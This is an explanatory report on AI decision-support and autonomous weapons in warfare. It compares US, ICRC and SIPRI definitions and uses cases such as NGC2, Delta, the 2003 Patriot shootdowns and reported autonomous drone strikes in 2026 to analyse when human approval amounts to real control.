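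The largest test of the NGC2 prototype took place in July in the Mojave Desert. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports that some soldiers lost access to parts of the system when connections failed, and others kept maps on whiteboards because they were still learning to use their tablets. The Army declared the system ready for more units. In U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026), Major General Patrick Ellis, the division's commander, called it "functional but not optimized". The same announcement credits NGC2 with shortening the path from sensor to strike but doesn't say by how much.

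GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026), an audit for Congress, cites an Army test report from early 2026 which found that the communications equipment for the Army's Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) system had performed well but had not been pushed to its limit. The testers planned to examine next how the data layer copes with poor or broken connections. GAO also found that the Army had no detailed schedule for equipping its units and no estimate of the full cost. *Timing to roll out US Army's NGC2 depends on funds, commander says* (Ceder, 2026) reports that in October the commander of I Corps, which is next to receive the system, said the pace of the rollout depended on funding.

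Britain's ASGARD has a similar purpose. It connects sensors, AI-assisted targeting software and strike drones. The British Army took a prototype to an exercise in Estonia in May 2025, a few months after signing the first contracts. The Army says ASGARD cut the time between finding a target and striking it from hours to minutes. Like most claims for NGC2, this one is about speed and doesn't cover how often the system proposed the wrong target or how it would perform against an enemy seriously trying to jam it.

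Ukraine's best-known system, Delta, combines reports from drones, satellites, radio intercepts and people on one digital map. CEPA's *The Heart of War* compares it to the operations rooms of the Battle of Britain, where staff pieced together reports from radar stations and human observers. Delta runs on laptops, tablets and phones, so many more people can see its map than could see the one in an operations room.

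Ukrainian forces can get a sighting to a gun by a shorter route than American forces use. A drone crew or scout spots the launcher, and someone checks the sighting before adding it to the shared map. The Modern War Institute's *Borrow What Works* explains that crews, analysts and commanders with permission can then use it. Kropyva, an application that volunteers began developing in 2014, is more direct. A scout enters the coordinates and the nearest battery receives them, according to the blog HelloUA (2024). The software calculates how to aim, and the gunner sets the gun's angle and direction.

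New America's *How Ukraine's "Uber for Artillery" is Leading the Software War Against Russia* describes GIS Arta, which compares target type, position and range, and assigns the mission to a suitable, available unit. This may not be the nearest battery, which could be out of shells or have the wrong gun. None of this requires machine learning. TATR, a 1980s program for planning attacks on airfields, also used explicit rules to pair weapons with targets. The big changes since then are that sightings arrive live and the assignment goes to a phone beside the gun.

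In August 2025 Denys Shmyhal, then Ukraine's defence minister, said that the Delta system had an AI component that helped identify Russian equipment, and that Ukrainian forces used Delta to destroy more than 2,000 targets a day. Janes, which reported the statement, noted that Delta's future role alongside Kropyva was unclear. Some Ukrainian drones can also attack without a link to their operator, which is a matter of weapon autonomy rather than decision support for commanders.

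The speed claims for Ukraine measure different things. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine cuts drone strike loop to 3–5 minutes*, summarising a New York Times report, gives the time needed to plan and carry out a drone strike with Delta as 3–5 minutes. A NATO official quoted in Euromaidan Press' *NATO calls new software developed by Ukrainian Army an “Artillery Uber”* said that Ukrainians could prepare a howitzer to fire in 50 seconds, against 20 minutes for German and Dutch crews. Neither figure isolates AI's contribution. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) acknowledge in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* that outsiders can seldom do so, because they often cannot tell which technology a system contains, let alone what part it played in a particular attack.

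Still, years of use in combat are better evidence of reliability than a two-week trial. Soldiers who can choose among several applications tend to stop using the ones that fail, and CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?* lists both Delta and Kropyva among the three most-used combat systems. Their popularity shows that they are useful to the people firing, but it is much weaker evidence about mistakes that harm people on the other side of the front.

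### At sea, in space and on networks

There is little public evidence from the other three domains. At sea, the Royal Navy tried two AI programs against live missiles during an exercise off Scotland in 2021. Startle monitored the air picture and alerted the operations room to possible threats, while Sycoiea identified incoming missiles and recommended which weapon to use against each. The Navy reported that the software helped sailors recognise threats sooner, but gave no rate of false alarms. Navies have good reasons to keep such figures secret, since an enemy could use them to design an attack.

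For space, the clearest documented use is again the MASH trial, in which Space Force personnel tested the planning tools alongside Air Force battle managers. A Space Force officer then led the crew in a later DASH trial. Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration in latest DASH* that this confirmed the hypothesis that the fundamental challenges of command and control are the same in every domain. This is plausible for mental workload, since both groups had to absorb a great deal of data and set priorities under time pressure. But it does not show that the same software will be equally reliable for air and space. Ohlund had said after MASH that the two domains work on different timelines and distances, and the published account of the later trial gives no error rates for either.

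In a small example from cyber operations, monitoring tools in the NGC2 tests detected an application behaving oddly and isolated it automatically while people investigated, an officer told Axios. Acting before a person approves is easier to justify here because malicious software can spread in seconds, and an administrator can switch the application back on if the alarm is false. A false alarm would do more harm if the application were directing artillery during a battle. Almost nothing comparable is public about choosing targets for cyber attacks, where both the access to a network and the method of attack are secret.

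### What is known about China

China's armed forces write a great deal about military AI. Their doctrine describes a future of "intelligentised" warfare, in which AI is used in every part of an operation. Under a related concept, multi-domain precision warfare, they would use a network of sensors and AI to find weak points in an opponent's forces and strike them with weapons from several services. This concept closely resembles joint all-domain command and control.

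Much of the evidence for actual systems comes from research papers. In 2024 the *South China Morning Post* reported that researchers at a Chinese military college had built a virtual commander for computer wargames, which worked only in the laboratory. Reuters reported in 2025 that researchers at Xi'an Technological University had used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job they said would take human planners 48 hours. Like the American speed figures, this comparison does not measure the quality of the assessments.

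Procurement notices are stronger evidence because they show Chinese units trying to buy AI for planning and target recognition, but they do not show that the products work or that troops use them. Sam Bresnick, an analyst at Georgetown University, read dozens of Chinese-language articles for a 2024 study and found that Chinese experts worried about poor data, vulnerable networks and whether commanders could trust the systems. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so it also lacks the combat data that Ukraine collects every day. China may have systems in service that outsiders have not seen, but the public record is much better evidence of its intentions than of its abilities.

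### Why a missile is easier than a city

The domains differ in how long people have to decide, how many other objects are in view, who might get hurt and how good the data are. Conditions also vary within each domain, so the comparison below is approximate.

| Setting | Time available | Clutter | Civilians | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile attack on a ship | Seconds to minutes | Usually low, but decoys and aircraft can confuse | Few, except in airliners and nearby ships | Speed and path measured directly by radar |
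| Planned air strike | Hours to weeks | Depends on the target area | Sometimes many | Often good, but can be out of date |
| Artillery in open country | Minutes | Vehicles, trees, decoys | Scattered farms and villages | Live drone video, subject to jamming |
| Fighting in a city | Seconds under fire, otherwise often hours | Very high | Many | Views blocked; a person's role often unclear |
| Attack on a satellite | Minutes to days | Debris and many other satellites | Few people, but many civilian services | Orbits well known, intentions much less so |
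| Cyber attack | Seconds to months | Large volumes of ordinary traffic | Shared civilian networks | Detailed logs, but attackers hide their identity |

Missile defence suits automation because people have very little time to react and the target is unusually easy to describe. An object closing on a ship at several hundred metres a second, a few metres above the waves, is very unlikely to be anything but a missile. Nadibaidze and colleagues note that armed forces have long used rule-based software to help detect objects in the sky. Such rules work here because the crew mostly needs to know an object's speed, height and direction.

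Alerts are also more likely to be right when there are fewer harmless objects to mistake for a target. The detector in the earlier example found 90% of launchers and wrongly flagged 1% of other vehicles, so among 10,000 vehicles only about one alert in twelve was right. If a detector with the same error rates watches 25 objects in the sky, five of which are missiles, it will flag on average 4.5 missiles and 0.2 harmless objects, and about 96% of its alerts will be right.

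In a city, the numbers are closer to those of the launcher search, and a target can no longer be described by appearance alone. A camera cannot show whether a man is a fighter, a civilian carrying a rifle for protection or a fighter trying to surrender. That may depend on what he did yesterday or what he does in the next ten seconds. Even if the software identifies him correctly, someone still has to judge who else is in the building and whether the attack is worth the danger to them, and more images of men with rifles would not settle those questions.

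Missile defence can go wrong too. In 2003 American Patriot batteries shot down a British and a US aircraft over Iraq, killing three aircrew. Picking out a target in a sky crowded with airliners and friendly jets has some of the same difficulties as picking out a fighter on a street. One difference is how dangerous it is to wait. A crew that hesitates over a real missile may lose the ship, whereas troops watching a suspected fighter in an apartment block can often keep watching. If he starts shooting at them, they can no longer wait and have little time to find out who else is nearby.

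## Where advice ends and a weapon begins

On some warships, the program that recommends a missile against an incoming threat can also launch it if the crew changes a setting. The program assesses the threat the same way in either setting, but after the change it is part of a weapon that attacks without anyone's approval. Governments have written or proposed rules for such weapons, and those rules do not cover software that only advises. The US Department of Defense, the ICRC and SIPRI define these weapons in similar words and agree about most of them, but they can disagree about homing weapons and about software that sends its recommendations straight to a launcher.

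### Three definitions

The most detailed definitions are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09:

- An autonomous weapon system is one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous one designed so that operators can "intervene and terminate engagements", including when the weapon fails, "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".
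- A semi-autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

Giving someone a stop button therefore does not make an autonomous weapon semi-autonomous. A weapon is semi-autonomous only if an operator has selected its targets. The directive defines target selection as the "identification of an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement". A particular formation of tanks could be a specific group, but a model of tank could not. An officer who sends a weapon to attack any launcher it finds has therefore not selected a target.

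The 2012 version of the directive referred to a "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the new text drops the word "human" but defines an operator as a person. An AI agent that approved another program's proposals would therefore not count as an operator.

An autonomous weapon is defined by what it can do and a semi-autonomous weapon by what someone intends it to do, so many homing missiles fit both definitions. After launch, such a missile looks for its target with its own sensor, called a seeker, and steers towards it. If a crew fired the missile without selecting a target, it might still find one. The Department of Defense nevertheless classes these missiles as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that maximize the chance that the seeker will find only the targets an operator selected. The classification therefore depends partly on how crews use the missile.

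The directive applies only to weapon systems, and it excludes unarmed drones, cyber tools and mines. It does not cover a program that lists targets on a screen, however much the list influences who is attacked. But it uses the definition of "weapon system" in the Pentagon's military dictionary, which includes the equipment and people a weapon needs to function. That definition could cover targeting software once a weapon depends on it.

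In 2021, the ICRC defined an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. After a person activates it, it strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a general description of a target. The user does not choose exactly what it hits or when.

SIPRI's Blanchard and Bruun similarly define autonomous weapons as those that, "once activated, can identify, select and apply force to targets without human intervention". A person may supervise such a weapon and be able to override it, but the weapon can work without them. It does not need AI either, so some people count landmines as autonomous weapons, though the US directive excludes them. Neither the ICRC nor SIPRI uses a middle category like the US semi-autonomous class.

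None of these definitions has become standard. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, complains that nobody can agree on what the term means and argues for a modest update to the directive, which the Pentagon is revising. Common Dreams, a news site, reports that in September 2026 a UN expert group agreed on a proposed definition as a basis for possible treaty talks.

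### Direct and indirect harm

Blanchard and Bruun distinguish autonomous weapons from advisory software mainly by what happens after a mistake. Suppose software mistakes a tractor for a rocket launcher. If the software controls an autonomous weapon, the weapon attacks the tractor unless something stops it. If the software only advises, the tractor is attacked only if a person believes the label and acts on it. Blanchard and Bruun call the first risk direct and the second indirect.

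The protection that human approval gives depends on how well the officer catches the program's mistakes. Say a program proposes 100 targets and is wrong about ten. An autonomous weapon would attack all ten. An officer who catches eight of the mistakes reduces the wrongful attacks to two, but one who catches only one still allows nine. With the second officer, the advisory program is nearly as dangerous as the autonomous weapon, even though the officer formally approved every strike.

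The two kinds of risk call for different safeguards. People can limit an autonomous weapon's target types, area and mission length in advance, and build in a way to stop it. The safety of an advisory system depends mainly on whether its users can check, challenge, correct or ignore its advice.

Blanchard and Bruun do not think decision-support systems and weapons always stay separate. How a system is classified depends on its settings, its connections and its users' orders, as well as its design. They point to experimental programmes that link decision-support software to fire control, so that the software can automatically cue a weapon for its user. This leaves fewer steps between a wrong output and the harm it causes.

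### One strike, five ways

The rocket launcher under the trees can serve as a test case. Suppose a drone watches a valley of 60 square kilometres that includes the farm, software searches the video, and a nearby battery has missiles with seekers that can recognise a launcher. The equipment stays the same throughout, and only the software's permissions and the people's tasks change.

| What happens | US directive | ICRC and SIPRI definitions |
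|---|---|---|
| The software marks the truck on a screen. People nominate it, choose a weapon and fire. | Software not covered; missile semi-autonomous | Decision support |
| The software nominates the truck. An officer approves it and phones the battery, whose crew fires. | Software not covered; missile semi-autonomous | Decision support |
| The software nominates the truck. The officer's approval also sends the coordinates to the missile, which launches. | Semi-autonomous, probably with the software as part of the weapon system | Decision support connected to a weapon; not autonomous if the officer really decides |
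| An officer approves attacks on any rocket launcher in the valley for two hours. The system attacks each one it finds after 20 seconds unless the officer stops it. | Autonomous, operator-supervised | Autonomous |
| Someone activates the system for the night with a description of a launcher. Nobody approves or can stop the attacks that follow. | Autonomous, with no supervision | Autonomous |

None of the definitions distinguishes marking the truck from nominating it as a target, as long as people do the rest. A program that puts 300 names on a target list has much more influence than one that draws boxes on a video, but both count as decision support.

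When the officer's approval also sends the coordinates to the battery, nobody looks at the target after the officer does. When the officer had to phone, the crew might have replied that the truck had just driven off. Sending the coordinates with the approval may also make the software part of a weapon system, in which case the directive's requirements for testing and for controls that operators can understand apply to it. According to Blanchard and Bruun, the ICRC similarly thinks legal reviews should cover decision-support software built into weapon platforms.

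If the officer instead approves attacks on any rocket launcher in a valley, the officer has chosen a type of target, not a particular truck. The directive does not count a type as a specific group, so the weapon is autonomous. The officer's stop button makes it operator-supervised, but it is still autonomous. People who use "autonomous" only for weapons that nobody supervises would disagree, so two people can argue about whether autonomous weapons already exist without noticing that they define the term differently.

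Even an officer overseeing an "operator-supervised" system may be unable to provide the supervision the label implies. Twenty seconds might be enough to look at one truck, but if the system finds ten at once, the officer has two seconds for each. The directive's definition is based on what the designers intended operators to be able to do, which may not be possible when there are many targets.

The definitions are most likely to classify a weapon differently when the area is small. Suppose the officer has watched the truck for an hour and knows it is the only vehicle within 200 metres. The battery fires a missile that starts searching for a launcher only when it arrives. Under the directive, this is a semi-autonomous weapon because the officer selected the truck and made sure the seeker was unlikely to find anything else. On a strict reading of the ICRC and SIPRI definitions, it might be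 autonomous, since after launch the missile matches what its seeker detects to a general description and no person intervenes. On a looser reading, the officer's choice of the truck counts as human intervention.

The circle around the truck is about 480 times smaller than the valley, but the missile does the same thing in both. The difference is what the officer knows about the search area. If a second truck drives into the circle while the missile is in the air, some of that knowledge is out of date.

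This also explains why the absence of approval after activation is not enough to define an autonomous weapon. Nobody approves anything after launching an ordinary fire-and-forget missile either, but the person who launches it has already chosen its target. The person who activates the system for the night has chosen only a description of what to attack. In Blanchard and Bruun's account, an autonomous weapon turns a general decision that people made in advance into an attack on a particular object.

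### Do an adviser and a homing weapon make one autonomous system?

When approval also launches the missile, the US directive treats the result as semi-autonomous. One could argue that it is really an autonomous weapon with a person in the middle:

1. What matters is what the whole arrangement does between detecting a target and hitting it. Dividing the work between two programs, or two companies, changes nothing.
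2. The adviser picks one truck out of everything in the valley and proposes an attack on it. That is the identification of an individual target for engagement, which is how the directive defines target selection.
3. The missile finds the truck and hits it without further help.
4. The officer sees only what the adviser shows, has a few seconds and approves almost everything. The approval therefore makes almost no difference to what the missile attacks.
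5. So the adviser and the missile together select and engage targets without any real intervention by an operator, which makes them an autonomous weapon system.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* distinguishes the software that combines intelligence and assigns tasks from the autonomy of the drones, and argues that "truly autonomous networked warfare" requires both. It predicts that the command software will eventually make decisions all the way from detection to the use of weapons. For now, a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike mission needs a pilot for every drone, as well as an engineer and someone to watch the sensors.

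Defenders of the semi-autonomous label would reject the second premise because, in their view, the officer selects targets from those the adviser proposes. The Department of Defense expressly allows a semi-autonomous weapon to find, track and identify possible targets, bring them to an operator's attention, prioritize selected ones and decide when to fire, as long as the operator keeps control of the decision to select. Gubrud (2015), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, likewise reads target selection as the function that separates semi-autonomous from autonomous weapons. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, compares semi-autonomous weapons to today's precision-guided weapons.

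If proposing a target counted as selecting it, a pilot who fired a homing missile at an aircraft that the radar had marked as hostile would be using an autonomous weapon. The term would then cover much of modern air combat, and a rule against autonomous weapons would ban weapons that few of its supporters want to ban.

The reply is right about what the directive means. A person who looks at the truck, can refuse and sometimes does has selected the target, whoever or whatever suggested it. But the reply doesn't settle the fourth premise, which is about how people behave. In an exercise, instructors could add false nominations to the list and count how many the officer rejects. An officer who rejects nine out of ten is selecting targets, but one who approves all ten has little real control, and the argument is then right about that unit even though it is wrong about the technology in general.

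The directive has no such test. It requires displays that trained operators can readily understand, and technology and data sources that the relevant staff can examine. It does not set a minimum time for approval or specify what the operator must see before approving.

A missile can hit the wrong target even when the officer approves the attack carefully. Suppose the officer studies the video and rightly approves an attack on the truck. The missile takes two minutes to arrive. By the time its seeker starts looking, the truck has driven off at 40 kilometres an hour and is 1.3 kilometres away, and a tractor of about the same size has pulled in under the trees. The missile selects and hits the tractor, which the adviser had not proposed and the officer had not approved.

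The Department of Defense would treat this as an "unintended engagement", a failure of a semi-autonomous weapon rather than a reason to reclassify it. That seems fair if such accidents are rare. But the directive calls such a missile semi-autonomous because crews follow procedures that keep other objects out of the seeker's view, and if this happened in one strike out of five, the procedures would no longer be doing that.

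### Warships and air defence

For decades, navies have used systems that both advise crews and control weapons. Aegis, the combat system of many US warships, connects radar, computers and missiles. Its crews enter rules for identifying threats by features such as speed, height and direction. In most settings, a person has to act before Aegis launches a missile. In the most automatic setting, it fires at objects that match the rules unless someone stops it. The crew can therefore move the same equipment from the semi-autonomous class to the operator-supervised one during a fight. Disasters can also happen when a person decides to fire. In 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner on its captain's order.

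Smaller ship-defence guns such as the Phalanx work in a similar way. A speaker on the ChinaTalk podcast episode *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* says that an operator facing too many missiles can switch on an algorithm that targets and hits them automatically. By the same account, about 40 armed forces have deployed autonomous weapons since the early 1980s, and many of these weapons run on fixed rules. They mostly attack objects close to the ship or base they protect, while a crew watches.

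Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which shows that a weapon can hit the wrong target with or without a person's approval.

The first was a British Tornado, which a Patriot battery hit on 23 March as the aircraft returned to its base in Kuwait. Both crew members died. According to the British inquiry, the Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the aircraft's system for identifying itself as friendly was probably not working. The soldiers in the battery had about a minute to decide, believed they were under attack, and fired. The inquiry found that the Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed if they had waited.

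On 2 April a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. This time the system had shown a ballistic missile that did not exist. Paul Scharre, a former US soldier who writes about autonomous weapons, recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that an officer ordered the launchers to "ready" without ordering them to fire. The system was in auto-fire mode, so it launched two missiles once the launchers were ready.

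Official investigations confirmed both shootdowns and the false classifications behind them. In the first case the harm was indirect, in Blanchard and Bruun's sense, because people accepted a wrong label and fired. In the second, by Scharre's account, it was direct. A person still gave an order, but did not understand what it would do. A panel of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the Army had trained crews to trust its software. Human involvement in the decision to fire did not save the Tornado, although a slower decision might have.

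### The drone attacks reported in 2026

Patriot and Aegis fire at objects in the sky, but press reports in June and August 2026 described drones that had chosen targets on the ground by themselves and killed people. The evidence for the two cases differs greatly in quality.

In the June report, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told *New Scientist* that Ukrainian forces had tested ten fully autonomous drones near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar two years earlier. According to OKO.press' *(Mroczna) przyszłość już tu jest* (2026), a Polish account of the report, the drones flew three to five kilometres towards the front and then switched to what he called "Terminator mode", in which an AI model searched for people, buildings and vehicles and attacked them. The unit that launched the drones had no contact with them and could not call them back.

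Kokhanovskyy said that the drones killed several soldiers and destroyed a truck, but this is an inference. No video shows the attacks, and nobody could see what the drones detected or targeted. Afterwards, the unit sent piloted drones to the area, found the casualties and concluded that the autonomous drones had caused them. Both sides fired artillery and flew other drones in the area, so something else might have killed some of the soldiers. Kokhanovskyy was not at the test, and Ukraine's defence and foreign ministries did not answer questions about it.

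Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) adds that Ukraine officially has no weapons in service that select and attack targets without human involvement, though an experiment would not necessarily contradict that. If the test happened as Kokhanovskyy described it, the drones were autonomous under all three definitions, since people chose only an area and broad types of target. But the only public evidence that it happened is one man's second-hand account.

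The Russian case has physical evidence. On 6 July 2026, a drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reported in August that Russian operators had programmed the drone to fly to the station. According to Ukrainian officials and drone experts, once it was near the station it selected its exact target by itself, most likely propane tanks. It hit a wall before reaching the target.

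The deaths, the existence of Russian drones of this type, and the computer inside some of them are well established. Ukrainian officials showed reporters the wreckage of two such drones that had failed to explode, and Nvidia, the American chip company, confirmed from photographs that each contained one of its small commercial computers. Neither was the drone that killed the three people. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the report, notes that the article does not show that drone's wreckage.

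The evidence that this drone chose its own target is indirect. The drones that investigators examined had cameras but no antennas, and the group of about six in which the fatal one flew sent no radio signals, so a remote pilot is unlikely. This does not prove that software selected the target, because a drone that flies to programmed coordinates needs no antenna either. Stronger evidence comes from the computer, which Ukrainian officials said was not encrypted. They said it contained terrain images for navigation and code that listed the kinds of object the drone would recognise and attack. If they are right, the drone could do more than fly to a point on a map. However, they represent one side in the war and have not published the code.

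Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. Ukraine says Russia has been testing these drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, says Ukraine has run its own tests in occupied Crimea. Meduza noted in August that nobody had reported deaths from the Ukrainian tests.

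The attack is weak evidence about how well the drone recognised its targets. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that the drone failed to get around a building near the station. A drone without target recognition could have made the same navigation error. People chose to attack a petrol station in a city. Kramer quotes local air-defence officials as saying that Russia has aimed these drones at pumps and propane tanks, as well as at military recruitment centres.

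Press reports called the drone fully autonomous. Whether it was autonomous under the US directive depends on what counts as the target. If the target was the petrol station, an operator selected it and the drone only chose where to hit it, much as a homing missile might aim for a ship's engine room, so the drone would be semi-autonomous. If the target was a propane tank, the software selected it from the tanks it detected, and the drone was autonomous. The directive defines what a specific group of targets is, but not how large an individual target may be.

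## What a person in, on or out of the loop can control

The officer who approves the strike on the launcher at the farm controls the attack only if the officer can stop it, knows enough to judge it, has time to do so and is free to refuse. When critics worry that software is choosing whom to attack, armed forces often answer that a person approves every strike, which assumes that whoever approves an attack controls it. In June 2026 the Pentagon said that it keeps a human "always in the loop for critical operational decisions", according to Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

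Research on the oversight of civilian AI, in fields such as hiring and medicine, breaks the problem down in a similar way. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, propose that a person oversees a system effectively only if four conditions hold:

- Causal power: the person can make a real difference to the system or its effects.
- Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation, including which action would prevent harm.
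- Self-control: the person can choose any of the available actions and carry it through.
- Fitting intentions: the person wants to do the job properly.

Time is not on the list because a shortage of it weakens the other conditions. An officer with five seconds can learn little about the truck, and one with half a second may not reach the button. On most philosophical accounts, the first three conditions are also what makes someone morally responsible, so an officer who lacks one of them doesn't control the attack and can't fairly be blamed for it. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and don't specify how much a given task needs.

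### Stopping the attack

An officer in the loop can stop a proposed strike by withholding approval, but this power extends only to what the software has proposed. If the officer rejects a strike on a truck that the software identified as a launcher, the rejection does not reveal a second launcher that the software missed. If the system keeps no record of the refusal, it may also nominate the same truck to a different officer ten minutes later. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-option" for a choice that only seems to make a difference, such as a stop button that doesn't work.

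Whether someone is in the loop also depends on which task the loop covers. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) gives the example of cruise control that keeps a car at a safe distance from the one in front. The driver is in the loop for driving the car but on the loop for keeping the distance. Similarly, an officer can be in the loop for firing at the launcher while nobody is in the loop for choosing which trucks appear on the screen. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, wants the Pentagon to drop the term, partly because a person counts as "in the loop" whether awake or asleep.

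An officer on the loop has to notice a mistake before stopping it. DiNapoli describes someone supervising a swarm of drones who cannot follow each one but can correct the swarm after learning that some of them acted wrongly. The officer may not learn of a mistake until the drones have destroyed a farmhouse, so this supervision can limit the number of wrong attacks but often can't prevent the first.

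An officer out of the loop can control the system only beforehand, by setting limits such as where and when it operates. Sending it over an empty training ground for an hour is much safer than sending it over farmland for a night.

### Knowing enough to judge it

An officer judging the strike on the launcher has to know what the truck is, who is near it and how far to trust the software in these conditions. Sebastian Elbaum and Jonathan Panter argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2024 that people won't have the time or mental capacity to assess such data independently of the machine, so human control is an illusion. DiNapoli replies that a conductor controls an orchestra without playing every instrument.

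An officer can control a decision without repeating all the software's work, but needs a way to notice its mistakes, as a conductor can hear a wrong note. An officer who sees only the label "launcher" and a score of 85% cannot tell whether the software is wrong. For that, the system must also show the footage, its age and its source.

Somebody also has to understand the software. DiNapoli imagines an analyst who carefully words a request to an AI platform for ten priority targets. If even the developers don't know how the platform produces its list, her control is illusory. DiNapoli points out that a soldier can fire a mortar without knowing any physics, but the people who built it must understand how it works. He thinks extensive testing can supply much of this understanding for AI, as Kepler worked out how the planets move decades before Newton explained why. But the planets still move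 as they did when Kepler studied them, while an image detector that passed its tests may still fail when conditions change, such as in snow.

A badly designed display can deprive people of control even when they are operating the equipment themselves. In August 2017 the US destroyer *John S. McCain* collided with a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The crew were steering the ship themselves, and the steering still worked. But control of it had shifted by accident from one station to another, and the crew lost track of which station had it. In the confusion the ship turned into the tanker's path. US accident investigators found that the design of the touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely.

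### Having the time

Some weapons leave their operators almost no time for judgment. The US Army's C-RAM gun detects incoming rockets and mortar rounds and fires hundreds of shells at them. An operator certifies the target first, but a former operator quoted by DiNapoli said this amounts to pressing a button to authorise the weapon, and that doing so comes close to the limits of human reaction time.

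Staff who review a list of nominations have more time, but how much depends on the length of the list. In an invented example, ten reviewers work for 12 hours, a total of 7,200 minutes. The software nominates 1,000 targets, one in ten of them wrong, and each goes to one reviewer. With 7.2 minutes per nomination, the reviewers catch half of the mistakes and reject 5% of the correct nominations. If the software then produces 2,000 nominations with the same error rate, the reviewers have half as long for each and catch only a quarter of the mistakes.

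| | 1,000 nominations | 2,000 nominations |
|---|---|---|
| Time for each | 7.2 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| Wrong nominations | 100 | 200 |
| Mistakes caught | 50 | 50 |
| Correct nominations rejected | 45 | 90 |
| Targets approved | 905 | 1,860 |
| Wrong targets approved | 50 (5.5%) | 150 (8.1%) |

Doubling the number of nominations triples the number of wrong approvals. The reviewers work just as long and still catch 50 mistakes. They would also have approved 150 wrong targets if they had reviewed the first 1,000 nominations at the old pace and approved the other 1,000 without looking.

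The result depends on an assumption about how fast accuracy falls as review time gets shorter. If the reviewers still caught 40% of the mistakes at 3.6 minutes each, 120 of 1,830 approved targets would be wrong, or 6.6%. A real unit would have to measure how review time affects its own staff's accuracy, ideally at the end of a shift as well as the beginning, because tired people find it harder to concentrate. Reviews are also shorter than average in busy periods. If 200 nominations arrive in one hour, each gets three minutes. Journalists have reported much shorter reviews from the war in Gaza.

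In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), computer scientists and psychologists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 test answers, or just under 15 seconds each. Participants often went through every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to learn where the AI was weak and concentrate on borderline cases. That approach is sensible for grading but risky for targeting, because operators who concentrate on borderline cases would not look closely at a tractor that the software labels "launcher" with 97% confidence.

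### Being free to refuse

An officer with the authority to refuse a system's recommendation may still find it hard to do so. Sterz and colleagues note that people who must file a report whenever they overrule a system may stop overruling it if they doubt they could justify doing so. They also warn against giving one person conflicting roles, such as a manager who has to hire the best candidates and also check the hiring software for unfairness. An officer whose superiors count both completed strikes and prevented mistakes is in a similar position, especially if they count the strikes every day but discover mistakes months later or not at all.

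People who can only approve or reject a proposed action may also not feel that they have a choice. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, had 274 people watch over a simulated delivery drone that ran into trouble ten times. Each time, the screen showed six possible actions, and participants had seven seconds to pick one or reject them all. Depending on the group, an AI system left six, four, two or one of the actions available. In the last round, every action led to a crash.

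Participants with only one available action felt less responsible for the crash than the others, and felt they had known less and contributed less to causing it. Participants with two actions felt about as responsible as those with six. Across all groups, participants rejected every action in under 2% of decisions.

An approval screen that shows one proposed strike resembles the single-action version of the study. Refusing is easier for the officer, though, because rejecting a strike at least leaves the truck and the farmhouse standing, while rejecting everything in the study could not save the drone. But if the launcher is about to fire on a town, the officer may feel that refusing solves nothing either. The participants were also not soldiers, nobody could get hurt, and the study measured how responsible they felt, not how responsible they were.

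The single-action group also decided faster and more accurately, because in the first nine rounds the AI always left the right action available. A developer who tested only speed and accuracy with a reliable system would therefore choose the screen that leaves people feeling least responsible. The advantage would disappear whenever the system proposed the wrong action, because people would have no better action to choose.

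### Two standards for human involvement

Many states and campaigners propose "meaningful human control", while US policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". These two standards dominate the debate, and neither is simply a rule about human approval.

The term "meaningful human control" became prominent through a 2014 paper by the campaign group Article 36. It has no agreed definition, and DiNapoli compares four proposals. The most demanding comes from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of scholars. It requires a commander to have full awareness of the target area, take an active part in the decision, have enough time to deliberate about the target and likely harm, and be able to call off the attack quickly. Article 36 asks for predictable technology, accurate information, timely human judgement and accountability. The International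 Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) adds limits on the targets, place and duration of an attack. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, asks for informed and conscious decisions, enough information to judge whether the attack is lawful, and tested weapons with trained operators. Its proposal is the only one of the four that does not require an ability to intervene.

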